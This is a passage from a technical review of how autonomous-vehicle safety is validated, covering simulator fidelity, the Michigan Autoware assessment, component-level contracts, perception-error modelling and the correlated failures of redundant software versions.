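The check is also much weaker for crashes than for near-misses. If a car crashes once in 100,000 scenarios, 500 real runs will almost certainly include no crash. A simulator in which the car never crashes would then match the real result. Zhao and colleagues therefore want separate evidence that the simulator's physical models are sound. They also note that a simulator can have the right overall failure rate but produce different failures from those in the real world, and that missing a real hazard is far worse than producing a false one.

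Different simulators can give different results for the same scenario. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, ran 592 scenarios in both a simple simulator and a detailed one. The simple simulators simplified vehicle motion and, in the tests of the driving system Autoware Mini, gave the software the exact positions of other road users instead of sensor data. The simple and detailed simulators gave the same pass-or-fail result in 62% to 79% of the scenarios, depending on the driving software.

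The paper's text and one of its footnotes conflict on which kind of disagreement between the simulators was more common, but a separate check shows more clearly how often the simple simulator missed failures. When the researchers took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% of the emergency-braking scenarios and 16% of the highway scenarios failed. The sample came from a search for dangerous scenarios, so the shares would probably be lower in ordinary traffic. In a third kind of scenario, where another car cuts in, each search with the simple simulator ran about 600 tests and found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches with the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures in about half as many tests.

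These results are good evidence against relying on a simple simulator alone. They do not show how accurate the detailed simulators are, because the study did not compare them with real driving.

### The Michigan assessment of October 2026

Researchers led by the University of Michigan have combined several of these tools in a safety assessment that an outside body could run without access to a car's software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its two tests. The Behavioral Competency Test uses chosen scenarios to check basic driving skills, and the Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic. *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

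The main system they tested was Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. Its ODD was city streets with a 30 mph speed limit, in daylight and sunny or cloudy weather.

#### The competency test

The first test assesses 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, turning left across traffic and stopping at a red light. They cover every type of collision between vehicles in the crash statistics for Washtenaw County, Michigan, as well as collisions with pedestrians. Together, these types made up 63.3% of the crashes reported there in 2021.

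For most skills, the researchers rated each case by how hard the car would have to brake or accelerate to avoid a collision, and compared this with recorded human driving. For example, when another car cuts in, a low-risk case requires braking at 0.27 to 1.96 metres per second squared, a medium-risk case up to 4.41 and a high-risk case up to 7.06. Tyres don't have enough grip on a dry road to brake harder than that. The researchers left out trivially easy cases and impossible ones, which would have produced false rejections. They ran each of the remaining 783 cases three times in simulation, and the car failed a skill if it had a single collision.

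Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. It failed the other eight by very different margins:

| Failed skill | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Responding to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 79% |
| Responding to an oncoming vehicle that enters the lane | 71% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning left across its path | 56% |
| Responding to a vehicle entering a roundabout | 46% |
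| Turning right | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 7% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning right in front of it | 3% |
| Turning left across traffic | 3% |

The system was often too cautious in the skills it passed. For example, it overreacted in 81% of the runs in which another car cut in. But it left too little margin in about half the runs in which a vehicle in the next lane drifted towards it.

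A pass here is weaker evidence than it may seem. Autoware passed the cut-in skill with no collisions in 108 runs. If its collision rate there were 2.6%, the same as in left turns, it would still have had about a 6% chance of passing, assuming all the runs were independent. The chance would be higher if runs were correlated, as three runs of the same case probably are.

Liu and colleagues claim 95% confidence in a pass on different grounds. They assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar cases, and they treat an easy case as representing a wider area than a hard one. Testers add cases until the calculated confidence is high enough. In the cut-in example, they assume there are no hidden failures around a passed case. The confidence level therefore depends on an assumption about how consistently the car behaves. Five of the eight autopilots in Li and colleagues' study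 violated a similar assumption. Autoware was not one of the five, but a general assessment cannot rely on that.

#### The crash-rate test

The second test estimates how often the car crashes in ordinary traffic, without waiting for rare events to happen by chance. It works as follows:

1. The researchers build simulated traffic that behaves like real drivers and sometimes makes mistakes. A simulated driver may fail to notice a nearby vehicle for a while, for example.
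2. They adjust how often drivers make each kind of mistake until the types of crash roughly match real records. In the finished simulation, human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data.
3. While the car under test is driving, the program finds the nearby vehicle whose possible movements are most dangerous. To rate a movement, it multiplies how likely a human driver is to make it by how likely it is to cause a crash.
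4. It makes that vehicle's dangerous movements more likely and lets the rest of the traffic behave normally.
5. It then uses importance sampling to correct the result. If a driver would run a red light once in 10,000 such moments, and the program raises this to once in ten, a resulting crash counts as one thousandth of a crash. For a series of altered movements, the program multiplies the corrections together.

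Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated version of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, which took around 936 hours of computing. The estimated crash rate was 0.00301 per mile, or one crash every 332 miles. This is about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers.

The exact ratio is uncertain because the simulated crashes include impacts at a speed difference below 5 mph, many of which would probably not appear in official records if they happened on a road. Even if only a fifth of the crashes were serious enough to be comparable, Autoware's crash rate would still be about 200 times the human rate.

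The test also showed that Autoware sometimes got stuck in a small roundabout after changing its path to avoid another vehicle. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, which a tester would have been unlikely to choose in advance. The developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it. Autoware also did not slow down for aggressive drivers when it had priority. It once stopped in the middle of a junction for a car facing a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic lights.

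#### What the assessment leaves out

The simulated tests bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave the rest of the system the true positions of other road users. Glare, missed pedestrians and wrong speed estimates therefore could not contribute to the crash rate, so the complete system might crash even more often. The tests also used a single route in good weather.

Matching the human crash rate is a useful check on the simulated traffic, but it doesn't show that simulated people react realistically to a driverless car. A driver behind a car that brakes for no clear reason may behave differently from one behind a human driver. The program also uses a model of human driving to estimate which movements are dangerous, so it may do little testing of situations that are easy for people but difficult for the car under test.

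The tests on the physical track were small, and the researchers describe them as a demonstration. They tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software on two of the skills that Autoware had failed, which were responding to a vehicle turning left across its path and to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. A dummy vehicle and a dummy child moved on low robotic platforms that the car could safely drive over. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five for each skill. Ten passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, so they are weak evidence that the Tesla is safe or that it would pass the full test.

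The researchers also had Autoware drive a real Lincoln MKZ on the empty track among simulated traffic, again without its perception software. They saw several kinds of crash, as in the simulation. In one, a simulated vehicle ran a red light, and Autoware braked but still hit it.

The conclusion about this system is clear despite the limits, because its estimated crash rate is far above that of human drivers. For a car with a rate close to theirs, the simulator's errors could easily determine whether it passed.

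### When to stop testing

Zhao and colleagues argue that the decision to stop should depend on how much remaining risk the assessors are willing to accept. Myers and Saigol show how to turn this into a limit for each class of scenario:

acceptable failure rate per test = acceptable failures per hour / occurrences per hour

A class that occurs ten times an hour therefore needs a limit ten times stricter than one that occurs once an hour. In their example, a common class may lead to a severe outcome in no more than 1 in 10 million tests. Ten million tests without a severe outcome would not be enough to show that a car meets this limit, because a car exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of the same result. The 3/n rule requires 30 million such tests. A car at the limit would also have three or more severe outcomes in 10 million tests about 8% of the time, so three severe outcomes would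 not prove that a car was over the limit.

A separate limit for each class also leaves the total uncontrolled. If a regulator allows every class the same number of failures per hour, a catalogue of 100 classes allows 100 times that number overall, and splitting one class into two raises the total further. The limit should therefore apply to the sum. Together, the tools in this section permit the following rule, which is to stop when

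Σ Opᵢ × Uᵢ + M × H ≤ the acceptable pfs

Uᵢ is the upper limit on the failure rate in class i, M is the Good-Turing estimate for unseen types, and H is the chance that the car fails in one of them. Without good evidence for a lower value, H has to be 1.

Suppose the acceptable pfs for the invented car is 0.001. With 95% upper limits for the three classes in the first table, the sum is about 0.0006. This sum is deliberately cautious, since all three rates are unlikely to be at their limits together. Adding 0.0006 for unseen types gives 0.0012, which is above 0.001, so the developer can't stop testing yet.

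Running another 20,000 easy merges, with two more failures, would reduce the total only to about 0.0011. Recording another 10,000 scenarios in traffic could reduce it more. If no new types appear and three of the six rare types appear again, M falls to 3 / 20,000 = 0.00015 and the total falls to about 0.00075, which is low enough for the developer to stop.

This assumes that the merges were real. If they were simulated, each upper limit must also include the simulator's possible error. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the tolerance of 2 percentage points would add 0.02 to the total, which is 20 times the acceptable pfs. Checking the simulator to within 0.0002 would take over 30,000 real merges. The developer would then have almost as much evidence from the road as from the 35,000 tests.

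The developer also has to decide on the number of tests in advance and start a new count after every fix. A car that fails in 1 of 1,000 scenarios has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random tests. If the developer makes five attempts, with ineffective fixes in between, the car has a 23% chance of passing all 3,000 tests in at least one of them. An assessor who sees only the successful attempt would overestimate the strength of the evidence, so the developer should report the failed attempts as well.

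## When component tests support a claim about the whole system

Testing a complete car tens of thousands of times is slow, and the count starts again after every fix. Testing its parts is much faster. One simulated drive in the CART experiments took about nine minutes. In that time, a computer that processes 100 recorded images a second could check a perception network on 54,000 of them. Faults are also easier to trace in a single part. If a radar on a test bench measures 15 metres per second for a target moving at 20, the problem is in the radar, whereas a crash during a merge leaves engineers to work out which of several causes was responsible.

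Developers want to use component tests as evidence that the whole car is safe. To do this, they need to know which assumptions about the rest of the car the tests depend on, how often those assumptions hold, and how a component's errors affect the car's behaviour.

### Splitting the driving task into layers

Christian Amersbach and Hermann Winner, engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, proposed functional decomposition. This approach splits driving into layers, such as perceiving the surroundings, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision, and tests each layer against its own pass criteria. They claim this reduces the number of test cases needed to approve a vehicle.

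Testing each layer separately takes fewer tests because the combinations add instead of multiplying. Suppose a merge varies in eight factors with ten values each, which gives 100 million combinations. If perception depends on only four of the factors, the planner on three and the brakes on two, testing every combination for each layer takes 10,000 + 1,000 + 100 = 11,100 tests.

The saving is real only if the pass criteria account for errors in several layers at once. Rain can make the sensors detect the other car late and also lengthen the braking distance. Each layer might stay within its own limits while the car stops too late. The developer has to choose the limits so that the worst combination of errors they permit is still safe.

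### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract is a way to set those limits. It states that a component delivers a certain behaviour whenever certain conditions hold. For the merge, the contracts could look like this:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Nothing hides the other car | Its distance to within 2 metres and its speed to within 1 metre per second, in a report at most 0.3 seconds old |
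| Planner | Reports of that quality, and a car that accelerates as specified | The car goes first only if it will clear the critical zone in time |
| Motor and brakes | A dry road | Acceleration of at least 2 metres per second squared and braking of at least 5 |

In the earlier example, the driverless car started 40 metres from the merge point at 10 metres per second. With exact information, it could safely go first if the other car was at least 72 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. Under the contract, the other car might really be travelling at 21 metres per second, might be 2 metres closer than reported, and might have driven another 6 metres since the report. The planner therefore has to wait unless the reported distance is at least 84 metres.

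Engineers can test the components separately by checking that perception stays within its error limits and giving the planner reports with errors up to those limits. The results support a claim about the whole car only if each component's guarantee is at least as strong as what the next component assumes. If perception guaranteed the speed of approaching traffic only to within 3 metres per second, but the planner assumed a smaller error, both could pass their tests and the car could still pull out with too little room.

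### How much risk the assumption contributes

Let A mean that the assumed conditions hold, including a dry road and a working motor and brakes, and let G mean that perception keeps its guarantee. If the contracts fit together, the car can fail in only three ways. The assumption is false, or it is true and perception breaks its guarantee, or both hold and the planner fails. Adding the probabilities gives

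P(failure) ≤ P(not A) + P(A) × P(not G | A) + P(A and G) × P(planner fails | A and G)

P(A) and P(A and G) cannot exceed 1, so leaving them out can only raise the total:

P(failure) ≤ P(not A) + P(not G | A) + P(planner fails | A and G)

Suppose the assumption is false in 1 of every 1,000 merges, and perception and the planner each fail in 1 of every million. The bound is 0.001 + 0.000001 + 0.000001 = 0.001002, and 99.8% of it comes from the assumption being false. Removing every perception error would lower the bound by 0.000001, while halving the merges that violate the assumption would lower it by 0.0005.

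By the 3/n rule, showing that perception and the planner are this reliable would take 3 million failure-free trials each. None of those 6 million trials would help estimate the largest term, because they all take place under the assumed conditions. To estimate it, the developer has to record real merges and count how often the other car is hidden or the road is wet.

The bound can also be far too high, because it treats every violated assumption as a failure. The invented car from earlier sections meets a hidden car in 1% of merges and a wet road in 4%, so its bound would be about 0.05, roughly 150 times its actual probability of failure per scenario. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of contracts in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They point out that contracts cannot quantify how safe a system is when a component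 does not meet its contract.

A developer can get a better estimate by testing the whole car in conditions where the assumption is false. Suppose the example car fails in 1 of 50 merges with a hidden car and 1 of 1,000 merges on a wet road. The first term then falls from 0.05 to 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.001 = 0.00024. Component tests are therefore most useful when the assumption holds, and the slower whole-car tests are most useful when it doesn't.

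### Components in series

The three-term bound does not require the failures to be independent, because each probability already takes account of what happened before. A common shortcut does require it. If a system works only when all ten of its components work, and each works 90% of the time, multiplying gives

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The figure of 0.35 is correct only if the components fail independently. If they always failed on the same occasions, the system would work 90% of the time. If no two ever failed on the same occasion, their failures would cover every occasion and the system would never work.

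Splitting a system into many parts also makes the target for each part stricter. Sifakis proposes a target of about one failure in 100 million hours for safety-critical autonomous systems, which he considers impossible to meet with current AI components. If ten components share that allowance equally, each may fail only about once in a billion hours, a rate that Butler and Finelli found impractical to demonstrate by testing.

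Multiplying reliabilities also assumes that any component failure makes the system fail, but tracking software, for example, can make up for a brief camera error. To find out which errors matter, engineers have to work out how a component's errors affect the whole system.

### A model of perception errors inside a model of the system

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for an experimental Boeing system that steers an aeroplane along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's position and heading from camera images, and a controller uses the estimates to steer. The analysis works as follows:

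1. Using 11,108 images, the researchers count how often the network gives each answer for each true position and heading. When the plane was pointing straight ahead, the network answered "straight" for 67.5% of the images, "left" for 30.4% and "right" for 2.1%.
2. They replace the camera and the network with a random choice that has these probabilities.
3. The controller steers according to the answer, and a simple model of the plane's motion gives its next position and heading.
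4. A program adds up the probabilities of every sequence that ends with the plane more than 8 metres from the centre line or turned more than 35 degrees.

In the published model, a plane that starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, has a 26.6% probability of wrongly turning right in the first step. It is then to the right of the line and pointing right, and the probability that it turns right again is 3.7%. The second turn takes it past 35 degrees, which is a failure. The probability of failing this way in the first two steps is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. Almost a third of the heading estimates are wrong when the plane is pointing straight, but the controller usually corrects their effect before the plane turns too far.

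The 1% depends on the model drawing an independent error at each step. Real images taken a moment apart are very similar. If a shadow caused the first misreading, it would probably still be there for the second, so two errors in a row would be more likely than the model predicts.

The same problem affects a safety check that Păsăreanu and colleagues added. The check rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong, and 82.1% of images passed it. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. If the pictures were independent, the chance of ten rejections in a row would be 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, but on a taxiway in bad light, all ten could be rejected for the same reason.

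The model also assigns a probability of zero to errors that never appeared in the data. The network never answered "right" for any of the 2,101 images of a plane pointing left. By the 3/n rule, that error could still occur in up to 0.14% of such images. The researchers calculated confidence intervals to allow for limited data, but ignored transitions they had not observed. They also could not compute these intervals for more than four steps within a two-hour limit.

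### When average accuracy hides the danger

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are representative and that conditions do not change. Watson and colleagues tested how much these assumptions matter by dividing the TaxiNet images into bright and dark. The network estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the highest probability that the plane would stray too far from the centre line during two periods of 20 steps each. They assumed at least a 90% chance that the plane started on the line and pointing straight.

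| Lighting in the two periods | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One average for all the images | 30.7% |

The average is about ten times too high for a bright taxiway and much too low for a dark one. If airports relied on it, an airport that operated only in good light could reject a system that worked well there, and an airport that operated at night could accept a very dangerous system.

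To combine two periods, the method also needs to know where the first one leaves the plane:

failure probability = risk in period 1 + Σ P(period 1 ends safely in state s) × risk in period 2 from s, summed over every state s

A second case study, with a simulated model race car, shows why the state matters. Each route had four segments. The car's highest probability of failure was 33.8% for four left turns, 6.9% for four right turns and zero for four straight segments. If each segment had a fixed risk, these results would imply about 10% per left turn and 2% per right turn, so the car should fail about 11% of the time on a route with a right turn, two straight segments and a left turn. The calculated highest probability of failure for that route was 51.4%. The straight segments presumably left the car badly placed for the left turn.

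Watson and colleagues also provide a rule for routes whose order nobody knows in advance. Engineers look for a condition on the starting state that every segment preserves. If the condition holds at the start of a segment, it must also hold at the end for the runs that have not failed. If each segment then has a failure probability of at most ε, a route of k segments has at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

In a small example with two states, a segment fails with a probability of 20% from one state and 10% from the other. Neither state may have a probability above 70% at the start of a segment. The risk per segment is therefore at most 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 17%, although the paper gives a limit of 15%. At 17% per segment, the combined risk over three segments is at most 43%. This rule resembles the one for series reliability, but it does not assume independence, because the per-segment limit ε applies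 to every set of starting probabilities the condition allows.

### Simulating stretches of road separately

Other researchers have divided the journey, rather than the car, into components. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) simulated straight roads, intersections, roundabouts and curves separately, then used the results to estimate what would happen on routes made from them. Their method extends one that Yalcinkaya, Seshia and others published in 2023, which could check only rules about the present moment. It can also check rules that depend on the past, such as a ban on nearly stopping more than once during a journey.

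To follow such a rule across segments, the program records how close the car has come to breaking it. If a car nearly stops once on the straight road, it enters the intersection with a count of one. The program also has to use importance sampling to correct for differences between the states in which cars leave one segment and the states in which tests of the next segment start. If cars leave the straight road at 10 metres per second twice as often as the intersection tests started at that speed, the tests that started at that speed get a weight of 2.

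The researchers used the neural controller built into the MetaDrive driving simulator. They tested four rules on each of seven routes, for 28 cases, and compared each estimate with 1,000 simulations of the full route. The estimates differed from the full simulations by an average of 3.9 percentage points. The largest difference was for a rule about sustained steering on a route with its segments in random order, where the separate simulations gave a probability of 42.6% and the full ones gave 31.0%. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute the gap to the starting states in the separate simulations, which did not match those on the full route closely enough.

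The direction of the errors is more worrying than their size. Two of the four rules were safety rules, which the researchers tested on five routes with a fixed order. In nine of those ten cases, the method overestimated how often the car obeyed the rule. Chance could explain some of the differences, but a method that usually overestimates compliance is a poor basis for accepting a car.

The method's speed is also easy to overstate. In 15 minutes, it produced an average of 14.6 times as many simulated runs as full-route simulation, partly because it ran the segments in parallel. Its estimates deviated from their reference values by an average of 0.029, compared with 0.039 for full routes. With equal computing time, the deviation was 0.038 for the method and 0.039 for full routes. Each method's reference was its own estimate from the earlier comparison, which used 1,000 simulations of each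 route or of each type of segment, so these deviations measure consistency rather than accuracy. The method's main advantage is that a developer can reuse the same segments for many routes.

The weighting also assumes that the controller acts only on the current state, which may not be true of an autopilot with memory. The experiments used rules that the car broke often, so the average error of 3.9 percentage points is very weak evidence about whether the method could measure a failure that happens once in 10,000 journeys.

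### Injecting errors between perception and control

A more direct way to find out what a perception error does is to create one and see whether the car crashes. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) altered the information that simulated perception software passed to the controller. They did not need to model a particular camera or network, because different faults can produce the same wrong information.

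In each run, the car had to cross a one-way street used by five other cars with priority. The researchers compared 8,695 normal runs with 9,661 runs with one of six kinds of error switched on. The odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high in the runs with an error. The published figures imply that about 1.3% of the normal runs ended in a collision, compared with 3.9% of the runs with an error.

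| Injected error | Odds of a collision compared with normal runs |
|---|---|
| A real car goes undetected | 5.20 |
| Part of the view is missing | 4.92 |
| The view is rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 |
| A car appears that does not exist | 2.23 |
| Information arrives 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.81 |
| Distances are wrong by a fixed proportion | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Rotating the view by 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, but the same rotation to the left had no significant effect, although a bench test would record both as errors of 25 degrees. The researchers think the difference was related to details of the scenario, such as the direction of the traffic.

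Many of the runs with error injection switched on probably contained no error. In half the conditions, the program decided once, at the start of the run, whether to inject a lasting error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. Given how the runs were divided, only about 18% of the runs in these conditions would have contained one. If the rest crashed as often as normal runs, about one in five runs with a lasting error ended in a collision. This estimate is much more useful to an engineer than the average odds because it separates how often an error occurs from how dangerous it is.

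The same reasoning casts doubt on the study's other main result, that errors reduced the smallest distance between the cars. In the conditions with lasting errors, the average reduction was 1.73 metres. If only 18% of those runs contained an error, and the others were like normal runs, the average reduction in the affected runs would have to be about 9.5 metres, which is more than the normal distance of 8.62 metres. Either something else differed between the two sets of runs, or the program did not inject errors as described.

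The collision results are more credible because the odds of a collision rise with the probability of an error. The odds were not significantly different from normal at error probabilities of 1% and 5%, and were 8.53 times as high as normal at 50%. But these results come from one junction and a simplified controller, so another car or junction would need its own measurements.

### When the inference is valid

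A developer can infer the safety of the whole car from component tests only after measuring how often the tests' assumptions hold where the car will drive. If the car detects that a hedge is blocking its view and waits or edges forward, that merge does not have to count as a failure in the bound. The bound's first term then covers only the violations that the car does not detect or cannot handle safely.

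The description of what passes between components also has to be complete. Waymo's school-bus failures, for example, came from an interaction between new predictions and an existing rule about priority vehicles. The description can also omit physical effects, such as hard braking tipping a car forward and changing what its camera sees.

The inputs in the component tests have to match those in use, which depend partly on the system's own behaviour. TaxiNet estimated the plane's position correctly for 84% of images taken near the centre line, but for only 25% of those taken far to the left and 36% of those far to the right. A worse controller would let the plane drift more often, so the same network would receive harder images. One safeguard is to check the results again on data from actual use. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), for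 example, derives safety guarantees from sample runs and then validates them in a deployment setting.

Finally, the requirement for each component must come from a hazard of the whole system. Suppose the developer accepts one collision per 100,000 merges caused by perception never detecting a car, and system tests show that one in five of these misses leads to a collision. Perception can then miss a car in at most 1 of 20,000 merges. By the 3/n rule, 60,000 randomly chosen recordings of merges without such a miss would support that claim, compared with 300,000 collision-free merges by the complete car. An average detection accuracy of 99.9% would not support it, because the average weights a parked car behind the vehicle the same as one approaching the merge point.

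## When component evidence does not add up

Suppose the driverless car's perception software misses the other car in 1 of 1,000 merges, which is far too often. The developer asks a separate team to build a second perception system, and the car waits if either system reports traffic. If the second system has the same failure rate and the two fail independently, both will miss the other car in only 1 of a million merges. But if they tend to fail in the same merges, the true rate could be a hundred times higher, even if the developer measured each system's failure rate correctly.

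### Why separately built systems fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when several components fail for the same reason. Some shared causes are easy to see in a design, such as a power supply that feeds two components. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) described a less obvious one: some demands are harder than others for every component.

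A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, such as a merge. The difficulty of a demand x, written θ(x), is the probability that a version chosen at random, from all the versions that separate teams might build, fails on x. For any particular demand, two separately built versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all demands gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

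Here p, the average of θ, is the failure rate of a single version. Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty, and the last step follows from the definition of variance.

Now suppose that 1% of merges are hard, and that each perception system misses the other car in 10% of the hard merges and in none of the others.

1. The failure rate of one system is p = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.
2. If the systems failed independently, both would fail with probability p² = 0.000001.
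3. They actually both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001.

The pair therefore fails in 1 of 10,000 merges, a hundred times as often as it would if the two systems failed independently. If one system has just missed a car, the merge must be one of the hard ones, so the other system's chance of missing it is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. The second system is still worth having because it cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten.

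The teams in this example never spoke to each other. Eckhardt and Lee prove that versions developed this way fail independently only if every demand that ever occurs is equally difficult.

Their model also covers systems in which three or more versions vote. Adding versions makes such a system more likely to fail on demands that most versions get wrong. If each version has a 0.6 probability of failing on a demand, a majority vote fails with probability 0.648 with three versions and 0.683 with five. If each version's probability of failing is 0.1, a majority vote of three fails with probability 0.028.

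### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1980s, advocates of N-version programming proposed having several teams write the same program separately and having the system use the majority answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently.

Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared 241 outputs per case with those of a reference program.

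Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

One pair of programs shows how strong the dependence could be. A program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a program from California failed on all of them. The California program failed on only 936 tests in total, so the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3 if the two had failed independently.

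Some of the shared faults were mathematical errors. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer's precision was limited. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. That mistake made one program fail on 231 test cases and another fail on 37 of the same cases. Knight and Leveson thought none of the shared faults came from ambiguities in the specification.

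Voting still helped a good deal. The published counts imply that an average group of three programs would have failed on about 37 of the million tests, compared with 702 for an average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number for a group of three would have been about one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, warn that these are averages and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

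### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had not used the method properly. They called the programming process casual, the acceptance tests inadequate and the six-page specification too small to allow much diversity. They also pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, in which six versions had very few identical faults.

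In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently. They also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification described the algorithms in such detail that its versions had less room to differ. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in a later NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which the researchers also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

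The reply is one side's account, but it seems right on the main point. A stricter process might well reduce shared failures. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Cai and others in which better training and stable specifications drastically reduced them. But fewer shared failures is a weaker result than independence, and only independence would justify multiplying the failure rates. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence did not hold for their programs.

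*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. The agent, the underlying model and the programming language varied, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Single programs failed on an average of 387 tests and voting groups of three on 131, so voting removed about two thirds of the failures.

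Ron and colleagues also report that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. That number is weak evidence for diversity, because a group with two perfect programs cannot fail whatever the third does. Unlike Knight and Leveson, they trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A clearer specification might therefore have helped more than another programming language.

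### Choosing differences that matter

Instead of leaving differences to chance, a developer can require them. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that have to use different methods. Method A makes some demands hard and method B may make others hard, so each method has its own difficulty function. The probability that both versions fail becomes

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

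The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair fails less often than independence predicts. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* reaches the same conclusion for redundant systems more generally.

For example, suppose one perception system uses cameras and the other uses radar. Each finds 1% of merges hard and misses the other car in a tenth of those. The result depends on how many of the hard merges are the same:

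| Share of the camera's hard merges that are also hard for the radar | Merges per million in which both miss the other car |
|---|---|
| All | 100 |
| A tenth | 10 |
| A hundredth | 1, as under independence |
| None | 0 |

A difference between two systems is therefore useful only if it changes which demands are hard. A camera and a radar respond very differently to glare, but a parked van may block the view of both, and hidden cars cause about 60% of the invented car's failures. Adding a different type of sensor in the same place would do little to prevent those failures, whereas a sensor mounted further forward might see past the van.

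Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from a model of the shared failures that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent them. This makes sense for the geometry mistakes, since a student who forgets the 180-degree case in Pascal would probably forget it in another language too.

Even small differences in the inputs can sometimes prevent a shared failure. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment with the 27 programs in which researchers slightly altered an input that had made a program fail, then ran the program again. Depending on the fault, it failed again between 0% and 99% of the time. The effect on a perception system would also depend on the fault. A second camera image taken a moment later may not contain a brief reflection that spoiled the first, but it will not help a network that has never learned to recognise a type of vehicle.

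### Mobileye's argument for needing fewer trials

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has argued that redundancy greatly reduces the validation driving it needs. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) makes this argument using a hypothetical car that combines several sensor systems by majority vote. A vote is useful because missing a real vehicle and detecting one that isn't there are both errors that matter. A car that waits whenever either of two systems reports traffic misses fewer vehicles, but it also stops for false detections from both.

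With three systems, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them are. There are three pairs, so if each system fails with probability p,

P(majority fails) ≤ 3 × c × p²

Here c is how many times as often a pair of systems fails together as it would if they failed independently. If c is 1, the systems fail independently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues required only that c be known and not too large.

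Suppose the sensors may make a dangerous mistake in no more than 1 of a billion trials. By the 3/n rule, testing the combined system directly would take 3 billion failure-free trials. If c is 1, however, each individual system needs a failure rate of no more than about 0.000018, which takes about 164,000 failure-free trials to show. This is the basis for the claim that roughly a hundred thousand examples would be enough instead of a billion.

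The saving remains large even with quite strong dependence. If c is 100, as for the two perception systems at the start of this section, each system needs about 1.6 million trials. But if the systems always fail together, c is 1/p and the saving disappears.

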